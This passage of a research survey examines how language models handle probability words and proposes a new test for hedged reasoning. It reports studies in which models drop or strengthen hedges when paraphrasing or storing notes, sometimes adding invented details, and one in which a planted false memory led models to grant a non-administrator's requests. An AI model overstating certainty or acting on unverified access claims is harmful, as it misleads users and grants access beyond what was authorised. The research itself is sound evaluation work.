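| | With gallstones (15.31%) | Without gallstones (84.69%) |
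|---|---|---|
| Flatulence | 39.25% | 43.07% |
| Very high amylase | 1.87% | 1.01% |

The question is how likely a patient with flatulence is to have very high amylase. The answer is the probability of both, divided by the probability of flatulence:

(0.1531 × 0.3925 × 0.0187 + 0.8469 × 0.4307 × 0.0101) / (0.1531 × 0.3925 + 0.8469 × 0.4307) = 1.13%

The nearest-word rule turns both figures for very high amylase into "almost no chance". A reader who takes that to mean 2% will conclude that gallstones make no difference and that the answer is 2%. This conclusion follows from the words but doesn't match the gold answer.

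Even in the numerical version, Schrader and colleagues allow a relative error of only one part in 10,000. They work out 1.132% for this question by hand, while the solver's answer is 1.1316399%, so the rule, taken literally, would mark their own answer wrong. Some of the GPT-4 Turbo answers marked wrong in this version may likewise be correct calculations that were rounded.

The uncertainty grows when one calculation uses several of these words. For example, varying only two of the five premises, each within the middle half of the survey's answers, changes the probability that it rained, given a wet street.

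| | "Unlikely" to rain | "Highly unlikely" to be wet otherwise | Rain, given a wet street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest result | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Medians | 20% | 5% | 64% |
| Highest result | 30% | 5% | 75% |

Two readers can therefore calculate perfectly and disagree by 38 points because they understand two words differently, in ways that are both common.

Knowing exactly how the program picks its words wouldn't solve the problem either. Under the nearest-word rule, "unlikely" can stand for anything from 15% to 22.5%, and "highly unlikely" for anything from 3.5% to 7.5%. With the other three premises fixed at their medians, the hidden answer could still be anywhere from 52% to 69%. QUITE's networks have many more words than this example, and a tenth of those words are second choices.

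RMSE is fairer because a close estimate scores better than a distant one, but it still combines two kinds of error. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's typical error of 34 to 39 points comes from information lost when words replaced the numbers, and some comes from bad reasoning. To separate the two, a tester could replace every word with its median probability, solve the network exactly and measure how far the results are from the hidden answers. A model can't be expected to do much better than that. Schrader and colleagues' results don't include this comparison, so we don't know how much of the error was avoidable.

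The few exact answers that models give when the premises use words are also hard to interpret. Schrader and colleagues take GPT-4 Turbo's 8.7% as a sign that it used the premises. This is plausible, but the model got 3.1% right without any premises, and some of its other correct answers may be to questions that the words do settle, such as those about impossible events or equally likely values.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a solver

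A language model doesn't have to do the calculation itself. It can translate the premises into a program and let a solver calculate the answer. For the wet street, a program in ProbLog, the language that Sileo and Moens used for their gold answers, could look like this:

```
0.20::rain.
0.10::cleaning.
0.95::wet :- rain.
0.90::wet :- not rain, cleaning.
0.05::wet :- not rain, not cleaning.
evidence(wet, true).
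query(rain).
```

The third line means that if it rained, the probability that the street is wet is 0.95. The last two lines record the observation and the question, and the solver returns 64%. The model has to interpret the text, but it doesn't have to apply any rules of probability.

Schrader and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, to do this translation, and prompted GPT-4 Turbo to do it without fine-tuning.

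| Translator and premises | Exact | Wrong | No valid answer | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, percentages | 54.5% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 0.244 |
| Mistral 7B, words | 1.3% | 32.8% | 65.9% | 0.319 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, percentages | 19.2% | 4.8% | 76.1% | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, words | 0.4% | 8.7% | 90.8% | 0.362 |

With percentages, the fine-tuned translator beat every other method by a wide margin and handled all three directions of reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's programs usually failed to run, but four-fifths of those that ran gave the exact answer.

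The failures were mostly syntax errors and mismatched names. For example, if the premises define `wet` and the question refers to `wet_street`, the solver cannot connect them. Errors became more common as the number of premises grew. When Schrader and colleagues supplied correct code for the premises, the small model had to translate only the observations and the question, and it got 87.3% right. Most of the failures therefore came from translating long lists of premises.

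When the premises express uncertainty in words, the fine-tuned translator has the lowest RMSE of any method, 0.319, which Schrader and colleagues present as encouraging. But about two-thirds of its programs produced no valid answer, and these were scored as answers of 50%. On the rest, the RMSE was 0.299, so the answers were still off by about 30 percentage points. The translator also had to turn each word into a number, which a fixed table could do more consistently.

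Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, found that translation can work almost perfectly when the text is simple. Their test, BLInD, uses only percentages and invented events, as in "If purple event is False, then grey event is True with probability of 39%". Each problem has two to ten events, all of which are needed to answer the question. An answer counts as correct if it is within one percentage point of the true probability. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on 100 problems of each size.

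| Method | Two events | Ten events | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44% | 2% | 14% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with worked examples | 78% | 7% | 29% |
| Python code for the arithmetic | 100% | 7% | 48% |
| Python code for a simulation | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| ProbLog | 99% | 96% | 98% |

In separate checks, GPT-4 copied every percentage correctly and identified every dependency, even with ten events, so reading the premises wasn't the obstacle. Using Python only for arithmetic didn't help much, because the model still had to work out which probabilities to multiply and add. For the simulation, the code only has to describe the network. The simulation then runs through the events at random many times and counts how often each outcome occurs.

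Most answers were either nearly exact or far off, because leaving out a step usually caused a large error. Allowing errors of five points instead of one therefore hardly changed the scores.

Differences in the tests may explain why GPT-4 scored 98% with ProbLog in BLInD while GPT-4 Turbo had a 76% failure rate in QUITE. Nafar and colleagues gave GPT-4 three worked examples in BLInD, while Schrader and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo none in QUITE. BLInD's sentences also all follow the same pattern, and its events are only true or false. Each event has at most one direct cause, so BLInD doesn't test explaining away, which requires two causes with a shared effect.

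More natural wording alone didn't reduce accuracy much. Nafar and colleagues wrote 100 new questions for short stories from CLADDER, a 2023 test of causal reasoning, and GPT-4 got 97% of them right with ProbLog. They conclude that the number of variables and the depth of reasoning matter more than the language. However, those stories have at most four variables and also come from templates, so they are much easier to translate than QUITE's premises.

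A solver can also provide training data for a model instead of answering for it. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model invents scenarios and translates them into probabilistic programs, and the programs' answers become training targets for another model. This makes training data easy to produce, but if a translation is wrong, the second model is trained on a wrong answer.

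### What newer reasoning models can do

All the scores so far are for models from 2024 or earlier. Models have since become much better at step-by-step reasoning and at calculating with numerical premises.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, compared two ways of training Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to answer questions about fully described networks of ten variables. They either rewarded the models for correct answers after step-by-step reasoning or fine-tuned them to answer directly. On questions that gave an observation and asked for a probability, the largest model did better with a prompt to reason and no further training than after fine-tuning to answer directly.

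Training that rewarded correct answers helped the two larger models, which learned to deal with one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one enormous sum. They also made fewer mistakes such as assuming that dependent facts were independent. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, rarely got a calculation right before training, and afterwards it mostly guessed instead of calculating.

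The newest results come from *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), which used CLADDER's program to generate 9,866 new yes-or-no questions. One CLADDER item describes husbands who set an alarm 3% of the time. The alarm rings in 22% of cases if they set it and in 74% if they don't. The question is whether the alarm is more likely to ring than not. The probability is 0.03 × 22% + 0.97 × 74% = 72%, so the answer is Yes.

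| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, with reasoning | Explaining away, direct | Explaining away, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | not tested | 72.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% | 97.3% | 98.3% |

Earlier reasoning models had come close to this. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 on 100 CLADDER questions. These scores aren't comparable with QUITE's, because CLADDER's questions have yes-or-no answers, for which a rough estimate is often enough.

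Clarke and colleagues argue that the high scores probably come from patterns in CLADDER's templates, which models may have picked up during training. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, got 87% right from surface features such as certain phrases and which of two percentages was larger. When Clarke and colleagues removed all the probabilities, which should make the questions unanswerable, the language models still scored well above chance. With various probabilities removed, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one case, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answer from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

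This is a good reason not to treat a CLADDER score as proof of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models rely on the patterns. General knowledge may help them guess when the numbers are missing, since the stories are about everyday subjects. When the numbers were given, GPT-5.5 got 95.2% right on CLADDER's stories that contradict common sense, so it wasn't just guessing from what it knew. Letting the models reason also raised their scores by 9 to 15 points, as one would expect if they were calculating.

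Clarke and colleagues also found that the models scored at chance on CounterBench, which tests reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. That is a separate skill from working out a probability from evidence.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models estimate probabilities from a table of past cases instead of from stated premises. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this perfectly when the outcome depended on no more than one feature. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five. The test's design may explain some of these errors, because the models had to guess how the features combined. The errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the same answers against another reasonable rule for combining them.

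Explaining away no longer seems to be a special weakness either. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) measures it as the difference that a second cause makes once the effect is known:

P(cause 1 | effect, no cause 2) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2)

In the wet street example, the probability that the machine came is 67% without rain and 10% with it, a difference of 57 points. In that study's own task, which also has two causes and one effect, people's answers differed by about 10 points between the two cases, less than they should. Most of the models showed a larger difference than people, and prompting them to reason step by step increased it further in many cases. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), an earlier comparison on a similar task, found that models' answers correlated with those of fitted Bayesian networks at 0.56 to 0.88, compared with about 0.77 for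 people.

None of these studies repeats the half of QUITE that states probabilities in words. A current reasoning model would probably do much better than GPT-4 Turbo on the half that uses percentages, especially if it could write and run code. With words, it would still have to choose a number for each of several dozen hedges, and more careful calculation can't recover the percentages that the words replaced.

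## Do models put the right hedge on a conclusion and keep it when they restate it?

GPT-5.4 usually picks a fitting word for a probability it is given, but most small models don't. Keeping a hedge is harder, and models often drop it or make it stronger when they paraphrase, summarise or store a statement. Any later reasoning then starts from the wrong probability.

### From a known risk to a word

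*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the choice of word separately from the reasoning that leads to it. In one scenario, a forecasting program has estimated the risk of a catastrophic flood next year. The language model sees 100 of the program's estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, which cluster around one of ten values between 0.05 and 0.95. It must then choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" through "about as likely as not" to "virtually certain". Other scenarios involve cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations.

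The main score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher probabilities:

fit = share of pairs in the right order × log(phrases used) / log(7)

A pair is two forecasts that received different phrases, and a tie in probability counts as half right. The second factor penalises models that use only a few of the seven phrases. The table gives the results for six of the nine models. Consistency is how often a model repeats its choice when given the same prompt again.

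| Model | Fit | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 |

Scores in the middle are hard to interpret. A model that picks at random among all seven phrases would score about 0.5, and one that uses only three phrases but always in the right order would score 0.56. DeepSeek-R1 7B scores 0.18, which is what a model would get by choosing at random between two phrases. A model that always answers "likely" would be perfectly consistent, so DeepSeek-R1 7B's high consistency doesn't show that it hedges well.

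The fit score also ignores how high a probability each word usually conveys. A model that called a 45% risk "likely" and a 65% risk "very likely" would not score any lower. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore compared the choices with the midpoints of published probability ranges, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and seven other models by 24 to 41 points. Eight points is close to the best possible result. On the IPCC's scale, "about as likely as not" means 33–66% and "likely" means 66–100%, so a forecast of 65% is at least 15 points from the middle of either range. If the midpoints all come from that scale, perfect choices would still be off by about 6 points on average.

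All nine models tended to choose phrases that were too strong, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point. This is surprising because models gave such words high numbers in the tests by Petridis and colleagues, and a model that takes "likely" to mean 80% should tend to choose a weaker word for 70%. Small models may interpret these words differently from how they use them, as their poor results in converting numbers to words and back also suggest.

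The models also had to describe how certain each forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that models lack reliable words for this kind of uncertainty. But the models had little reason to use the whole range, because even the most scattered estimates have a standard deviation of only about 7 points, and a reader could fairly call every forecast "somewhat certain". The score also ranks forecasts by a hypothetical sample size, which doesn't always match how scattered the estimates look. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ranked them by spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

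### When a model hedges its own answer

A model's hedges about its own answers are a poor guide to how often it is right. Duan and colleagues combined earlier studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings each. They then had models answer quiz questions with hedges, and gave the expressions the values that best predicted which answers were correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" came out at 0.36, compared with 0.85 in the human table, and "likely" at 0, compared with 0.66. But Duan and colleagues warn that the values are unstable for rarely used expressions. To steady them, they pull the values of similarly spelled expressions together. If their method compares runs of three letters, it treats "likely" as closer to "unlikely" than to "very likely". The published values also run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests rescaling, so the 0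 may only mean that "likely" had the lowest value on the list.

A model might still use each hedge consistently, with a meaning of its own. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They measured a model's confidence in a hedged sentence by how rarely its repeated answers contradicted that sentence. GPT-5's average confidence for a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge to within 11 points on the same kind of question, but only to within 26 points on other kinds. Predictions for the other 12 models also got worse when the kind of question changed.

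### One hedged note in a crowded memory

Many AI assistants keep notes from past conversations, and a model shortens these notes to save space. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested which hedges survive this shortening. Kwon invented 60 claims about office projects, medicine, news and other everyday matters, and gave each a source and a degree of certainty. For the claim that a patient is allergic to penicillin, for example, the source is the patient's adult son and nobody has checked the records. Kwon wrote two versions of each claim with the same content, one with the source and certainty in a bracketed aside and the other with them on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY.

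One of the claims is that two contractor seats were approved for next quarter. In the bracketed version, a model received this note with seven unrelated ones and had to reduce all eight to at most 12 words in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stored "Contractor seats approved next quarter (pending)", while Claude Haiku 4.5 stored "Two contractor seats approved Q1". Haiku turned a hedged claim into a fact and added a specific quarter. Sonnet kept some doubt, although "approved (pending)" could also mean that the seats are approved but not yet filled. Both models used about 20 words for the whole list, so Haiku could have kept a one-word hedge without going much further over the limit.

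To score the results, Kwon gave a model only the stored text and the original claim with its hedge removed. The model decided whether the text stated the claim as fact, qualified it, or left it out. It classified Sonnet's version of the contractor claim as qualified and Haiku's as fact. The next table shows the results for all 60 claims when Haiku had 25 words for eight notes, with percentages rounded.

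| Outcome | Labelled lines | Bracketed aside |
|---|---|---|
| Claim kept with a hedge | 44% | 21% |
| Claim stored as fact | 11% | 28% |
| Claim left out | 45% | 52% |

Storing an uncertain claim as fact adds false information, which is a different error from leaving the claim out. Of the claims Haiku kept, about 80% still had a hedge when the original used labelled lines, compared with 43% when it used a bracketed aside. Across both word limits, the labels raised the share of all claims kept with a hedge from 14% to 30% for Haiku and from 41% to 56% for Sonnet. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing Haiku again. The result was almost the same, with 13% kept with a hedge without labels and 29% with them.

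Padding the note with an irrelevant sentence didn't help either model, so extra length doesn't explain the difference. Adding labels to otherwise identical lines raised survival by 10 points for Haiku and 13 for Sonnet. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences instead of clipped phrases raised it by 12.5 points for Haiku and hardly at all for Sonnet. The labels worked least well when two sources disagreed, because the format has only one line for the source.

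The test provides only limited evidence about likelihood words, because its hedges mostly concern hearsay, such as "rumor" or "unconfirmed", and its scoring accepts any sign of doubt. If a model restated "almost certain" as "might", the scoring would still count the hedge as kept.

Hedges also disappear in memory software that people use. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0, a widely known memory product, on ten hedged pieces of hearsay. The software stored eight, and an automatic check flagged five of those as having lost something that marked the claim as uncertain. Mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access" into a statement that Alice had been promoted around late July or early August 2026, a date that wasn't in the original.

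How common this is depends on the material. Of the memories that a human labeller considered misleading, 11 of 20 from conversations full of hearsay were misleading because they had lost a hedge, source or similar qualification, compared with 2 of 29 from business emails. Most of the misleading memories from the emails contained claims that the model had invented or wrongly inferred. *Explicit, Not Longer* later describes these figures as shares of all stored memories, which makes the problem look larger than it is.

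### Certainty gained in paraphrases and summaries

Models change hedges even when they have enough space to keep them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. Its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical person's did, although people agreed little with one another.

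In one example, a heart outline that "appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size". In another, where the task was to write in plain language for patients, a finding "concerning for pneumonia" became one "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". The second rewrite still has a hedge, so a test that checks only for lost hedges would miss the change.

Depending on the model, 38% to 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings differed in certainty from the originals, as did 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. These figures include slight differences, some of which must be noise in the judgments. Noise should produce increases and decreases about equally often, so the direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. Across paraphrasing and looser rewriting, three of the five models strengthened the certainty of scientific findings at least 1.5 times as often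 as they weakened it, and four did so with radiology sentences. The exception in radiology, Llama 3.3 70B, weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

The imbalance was larger when models worked on whole academic abstracts, including when they summarized them. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed. Belem and colleagues consider these results preliminary because they haven't checked the judgments on whole texts against people's judgments. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese videos lost mainly conversational hedges, while formal hedges became slightly more common.

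Repeated paraphrasing makes the problem worse in some texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain in one paraphrase and 40% after paraphrasing its own output five times. With scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first paraphrase.

Belem and colleagues found that telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty helped only partly. The models no longer raised certainty much more often than they lowered it, but they still changed it in about 40% of rewritten scientific findings. The models' own opinions don't seem to be the cause, because whether a model agreed with a scientific claim had almost no relation to whether it made the claim more certain. In the 2024 tests with true and false facts, however, models' beliefs had clearly affected how they read hedges.

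### How a lost hedge damages later reasoning

If Ana and Ben each have a 70% chance of being at the shop, which we can call "likely", and the two facts are independent, the probability that both are there is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If a model's memory contains only "Ana is at the shop", without the "likely", the same calculation gives 1 × 0.7 = 70%, so the model concludes that both are likely to be there. The conclusion is wrong because the premise about Ana changed, although the reasoning is correct. If both hedges are lost, the model concludes that both are certainly there.

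The damage depends on the hedge. The next table combines various first facts with a second, independent fact that is "likely".

| Hedge on the first fact | Both true, hedge kept | Both true, hedge lost |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (95%) | 67% | 70% |
| Highly likely (90%) | 63% | 70% |
| Likely (70%) | 49% | 70% |
| About even (50%) | 35% | 70% |
| Unlikely (20%) | 14% | 70% |

Losing "almost certain" hardly matters, while losing "unlikely" multiplies the probability by five. A count of surviving hedges treats these losses as equal.

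Models take hedges in their memory into account. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), five models decided whether to grant requests from Alice, who was not an administrator. When their notes stated as fact that she was one, all five models granted 81% of the requests, but when the notes said "probably", they granted between 0% and 40%. Models can also wrongly grant requests when nobody has planted a false claim. In a case where Alice had been an administrator and the memory was not updated when she stopped being one, two memory products kept the old claim as a plain fact, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted 69% of the requests with one product and 75% with the other.

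The same loss can occur between the parts of a larger system. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one component may compare several possible answers but have to pass on just one. The next component then uses that answer as a premise, without any information about whether the alternatives were nearly as probable.

A claim stored as fact is also hard to correct. If a doctor thinks a patient is likely to recover, a second doctor's independent doubts should lower the estimate. But if the first opinion is stored as "the patient will recover", the odds of recovery are infinite, and no finite evidence can lower them. *Belief Memory* (2026) reports that a stored conclusion can also discourage the search for new evidence. If a program's memory contains "API X failed" (an API is a connection to another program), the program becomes less likely to try the connection again and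 discover that it works.

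## How should a new test be built?

A new test works best when its items come in small groups whose members differ in only one respect, so that a wrong answer shows which step failed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 tests of language models by 29 experts. In 61% of the tests, the ability being tested consisted of several smaller ones, which the paper recommends measuring separately. For hedged statements, the smaller abilities are interpreting the words, combining the probabilities and choosing a word for the result.

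### Choosing the words and facts

The first step is to choose likelihood words on which people agree. The table uses Thimons's figures for the 2026 survey.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 90–99 |
| Likely | 75 | 60–85 |
| About even | 50 | 50–50 |
| Almost no chance | 2 | 1–10 |
| Might happen | 40 | 15–60 |
| Realistic possibility | 60 | 25–80 |

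The first four phrases are good choices because their ranges don't overlap. The last two cover so much of the scale that almost any answer would be defensible.

The facts should be invented and have no obvious connection, such as "Mara's parcel contains a scarf" and "Oskar's bicycle is green".

A second set should pair true and false statements to measure how much the model's own beliefs interfere with its reasoning. For example, Rosa thinks it likely that the chemical symbol for iron is Fe in one item and Ir in the matching item. The tester must ask what follows from Rosa's estimates, and should check separately that the model knows the symbol.

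### A family of eight items

Here is the first item of a family:

> It is likely that Mara's parcel contains a scarf. Chances are about even that Oskar's bicycle is green. The two facts are unrelated: learning one would not change the chance of the other.
>
> Going only by these statements, what follows about the chance that both facts are true?
>
> Below 45% / 45% to 55% / Above 55% / Cannot be determined

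The question asks what follows from the statements, because questions such as "Is it false that ...?" cause trouble when the statements leave the matter open. The answers are ranges of numbers because no phrase with an agreed meaning fits a result of 37.5%. A separate set of items can test word choice.

Three more items change either the conclusion or the sentence about how the facts are related. In the fourth item, the sentence about how they are related becomes "The two facts may be connected, but we don't know how." Each of the four items also has a numeric version, which replaces "likely" with a 75% chance and "about even" with a 50% chance.

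| Items (words, numbers) | Conclusion | Relation | Probability | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | Both are true | Unrelated | 37.5% | Below 45% |
| 2, 6 | At least one is true | Unrelated | 87.5% | Above 55% |
| 3, 7 | Exactly one is true | Unrelated | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| 4, 8 | Exactly one is true | Unknown | 25–75% | Cannot be determined |

The gold answers in this family don't depend on exactly how a reader interprets "likely". If it means anything from 60% to 85%, the probability of both facts being true is between 30% and 42.5%, and the probability of at least one being true is between 80% and 92.5%. The probability of exactly one being true is always 50% if the facts are unrelated, because whether or not the parcel contains a scarf, the bicycle fact has an even chance of having the opposite truth value.

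The family also detects the wrong methods that work well on the test by Sileo and Moens. A model that averages the two premises computes 62.5% every time, so it answers "above 55%" to all eight items and gets two right. Repeating the stronger word has the same result. A model that always multiplies answers "below 45%" to all eight and also gets only two right.

A family of test items that combine two independent "likely" facts would work less well. Readers who take "likely" to mean anything from 60% to 85% can put the probability that both facts are true anywhere from 36% to 72%. A model that reads "likely" as 70% and repeats that number, without combining the two probabilities, would fall within this range, so the test would miss its mistake.

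### What the numeric twins show

A worded item and its numeric twin have the same gold answer, so comparing the two helps to locate an error.

| With words | With numbers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error on this item |
| Wrong | Right | The model can combine probabilities but doesn't get the right ones from the words |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model combines probabilities incorrectly |
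| Right | Wrong | A lucky guess or a shortcut |

If only the worded item is wrong, the tester can ask for the probability that the parcel contains a scarf. If the model answers 95%, it has read "likely" as closer to "almost certain", and its answer of "45% to 55%" that both facts are true is correct for that reading (0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5%). If it answers 75%, its reading of the word is right but it didn't calculate with it, perhaps because nothing in the prompt looked like arithmetic.

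A test that starts with the word and takes its number from a survey avoids the problem with Schrader and colleagues' paired premises. In those pairs, the worded version no longer contained enough information for an exact answer.

A third version could give the meaning in brackets, as in "likely (60–85%)". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this format in *Verbal probabilities*, an experiment with 924 participants. Readers' interpretations matched an official guideline 66% of the time when the text gave the range in brackets, and 32% of the time when it gave no guideline. Brackets show a model which range the test assigns to a word, but the human result suggests that they don't fully replace a reader's own sense of it.

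### Balancing the answers

Each gold answer is correct for two of the eight items, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 25%. But if every family used "likely" and "about even", a model could get most of the answers from the conclusion alone, because the answer would always be "below 45%" for "both" and "above 55%" for "at least one". Varying the pair of words across families breaks this link.

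| Premises | Both | At least one | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, about even | Below (37.5%) | Above (87.5%) | Middle (50%) |
| Almost certain, almost certain | Above (90%) | Above (99.8%) | Below (9.5%) |
| Almost no chance, almost no chance | Below (0.04%) | Below (4%) | Below (4%) |
| Almost certain, almost no chance | Below (2%) | Above (95%) | Above (93%) |
| Almost certain, about even | Middle (47.5%) | Above (97.5%) | Middle (50%) |
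| Almost no chance, about even | Below (1%) | Middle (51%) | Middle (50%) |
| About even, about even, relation unknown | Undetermined (0–50%) | Undetermined (50–100%) | Undetermined (0–100%) |

Every column now contains all four answers, but not equally often. If the test used each row once, a model following the rule "below for both, above for at least one" would still get 8 of those 14 items right. The program should draw individual items from the table until each conclusion has the same number of each gold answer.

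The sentence about an unknown relation can also give away the answer if the answer is "cannot be determined" whenever that sentence appears. Some items should include the sentence but have a definite answer. For example, if two facts are each almost certain, they are probably both true, however they are related. Even if a reader takes "almost certain" to mean only 90%, the probability that both are true is at least 80%.

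A baseline can reveal any remaining clues. The tester gives the model the conclusion and the four options without the premises, and tells it to choose one. A model that scores well above 25% has found a clue in the conclusions or options. Training a simple classifier on the conclusions is also worthwhile, because fine-tuned models can learn patterns that a model that hasn't been fine-tuned would miss. Short programs that always average, always multiply or always repeat a premise show what each wrong method would score on the finished test.

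### Running the test on models and people

The program should vary the names, objects, order of premises and order of options. Changing one of these at a time produces matched pairs of original and changed items, which let the tester check whether that change affects the answers. The program should also vary the sentence frames, with variants such as "Mara's parcel probably contains a scarf", but any new likelihood word needs its own entry in the dictionary.

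A new test should run every item both with and without step-by-step reasoning, because some models fail when they answer directly but succeed when they can reason first. The prompt should ask for the final answer on a separate line. The test should count unusable answers separately from wrong ones, since a model that doesn't follow the format may still have reasoned well. Hasan and colleagues had to restrict Qwen3 4B to Yes or No because up to 96% of its unrestricted answers were neither.

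People should answer the same items as the models. Only 32% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people. The human answers shouldn't determine the gold answers, but they can show whether the wording is clear. If people who solve the numeric twin often miss the worded item, the worded item probably has a problem. Each person should see only one version of an item during the main test, because seeing the numbers would affect how they read the words.

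A few items should appear twice, to measure how consistently people answer. In Kucharski's quiz, everyone compared one pair of phrases at the beginning and at the end, with the phrases in reverse order the second time. If people contradict themselves on 10% of repeated items, a 10% disagreement between a model and people means little.

### Scoring numbers and words

A second run can ask for a percentage instead of offering four options. This gives more detail, but the scoring has to allow for different readings of the words. For each premise, the tester takes the range covering the middle 80% of human answers, calculates the conclusion at both ends, and accepts anything in between. For Mara and Oskar:

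- Both: 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% to 0.85 × 0.50 = 42.5%
- At least one: 1 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 80% to 1 − 0.15 × 0.50 = 92.5%
- Exactly one: 50%

The last range is a single point because nearly everyone reads "about even" as 50%, so it needs a margin of a few points. People round heavily. In Kucharski's account of the quiz, more than half of the estimates were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. If models round too, a good estimate would fail when the range excludes the nearest round number.

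If an item doesn't state how the facts are related, scoring should accept any answer within the bounds set by probability theory. For the parcel and the bicycle, the probability that both facts are true can be anywhere from 25% to 50% if "likely" means 75%, and from 10% to 50% if other common readings of "likely" are allowed. Such a wide range catches few mistakes, so there is good reason to state the relation.

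Answers in words can follow the same principle. For "at least one", a tester would accept "a very good chance" and "highly likely", since the human ranges for both (70–90% and 75–95%) overlap 80–92.5%.

With the four-option format, the tester should report the accuracy for each gold answer and the lowest of the four. This extends the competence floor to more than two answers, so a model that guesses evenly scores about 25%, compared with 50% when there are two options.

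The tester should also decide before the test how much weight to give each kind of item in the average. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy with five weightings of the same answers, and a model's highest and lowest results differed by 4.7 points on average.

### Checks that need no dictionary

Some checks work whatever a model means by "likely". The tester asks for percentages in separate conversations, always with the same premises, and compares the answers. For any two facts A and B:

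- P(A and B) can't be higher than P(A) or P(B).
- P(A or B) can't be lower than P(A) or P(B).
- P(A) + P(not A) = 100%.
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).
- P(exactly one) = P(A or B) − P(A and B).

Here "or" means that at least one of the facts is true. The rules hold whether or not the facts are related. Suppose a model gives the scarf a probability of 80%, the green bicycle 50%, both together 40% and at least one 90%. It passes the fourth check, because each side adds up to 130%. If it gave both together 60%, it would break the first rule, because the two facts together can't be more probable than the green bicycle alone.

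A model that answers 50% to everything passes the first four checks. It fails the last one because its other answers imply that the probability of exactly one is zero, not 50%. The set should therefore include that check, and the test should report coherence scores alongside accuracy, because a model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

When the facts are unrelated, the test can also check directly whether the model multiplies their probabilities. If the model takes "likely" to mean 85% and "about even" to mean 50%, it should give a 42.5% chance that a "likely" fact and an "about even" fact are both true. The difference between 42.5% and its actual answer measures how well it combines the probabilities it assigns to these words. All these checks need a tolerance of perhaps five percentage points for rounding.

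### How many items are enough?

A score always involves some luck in which items the program happened to generate. Only 16% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 400 items and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or about 4 points either way. Halving it takes four times as many items. If the items are split evenly among the four gold answers, each answer has only 100, so accuracy on those items has a margin of about 8 points.

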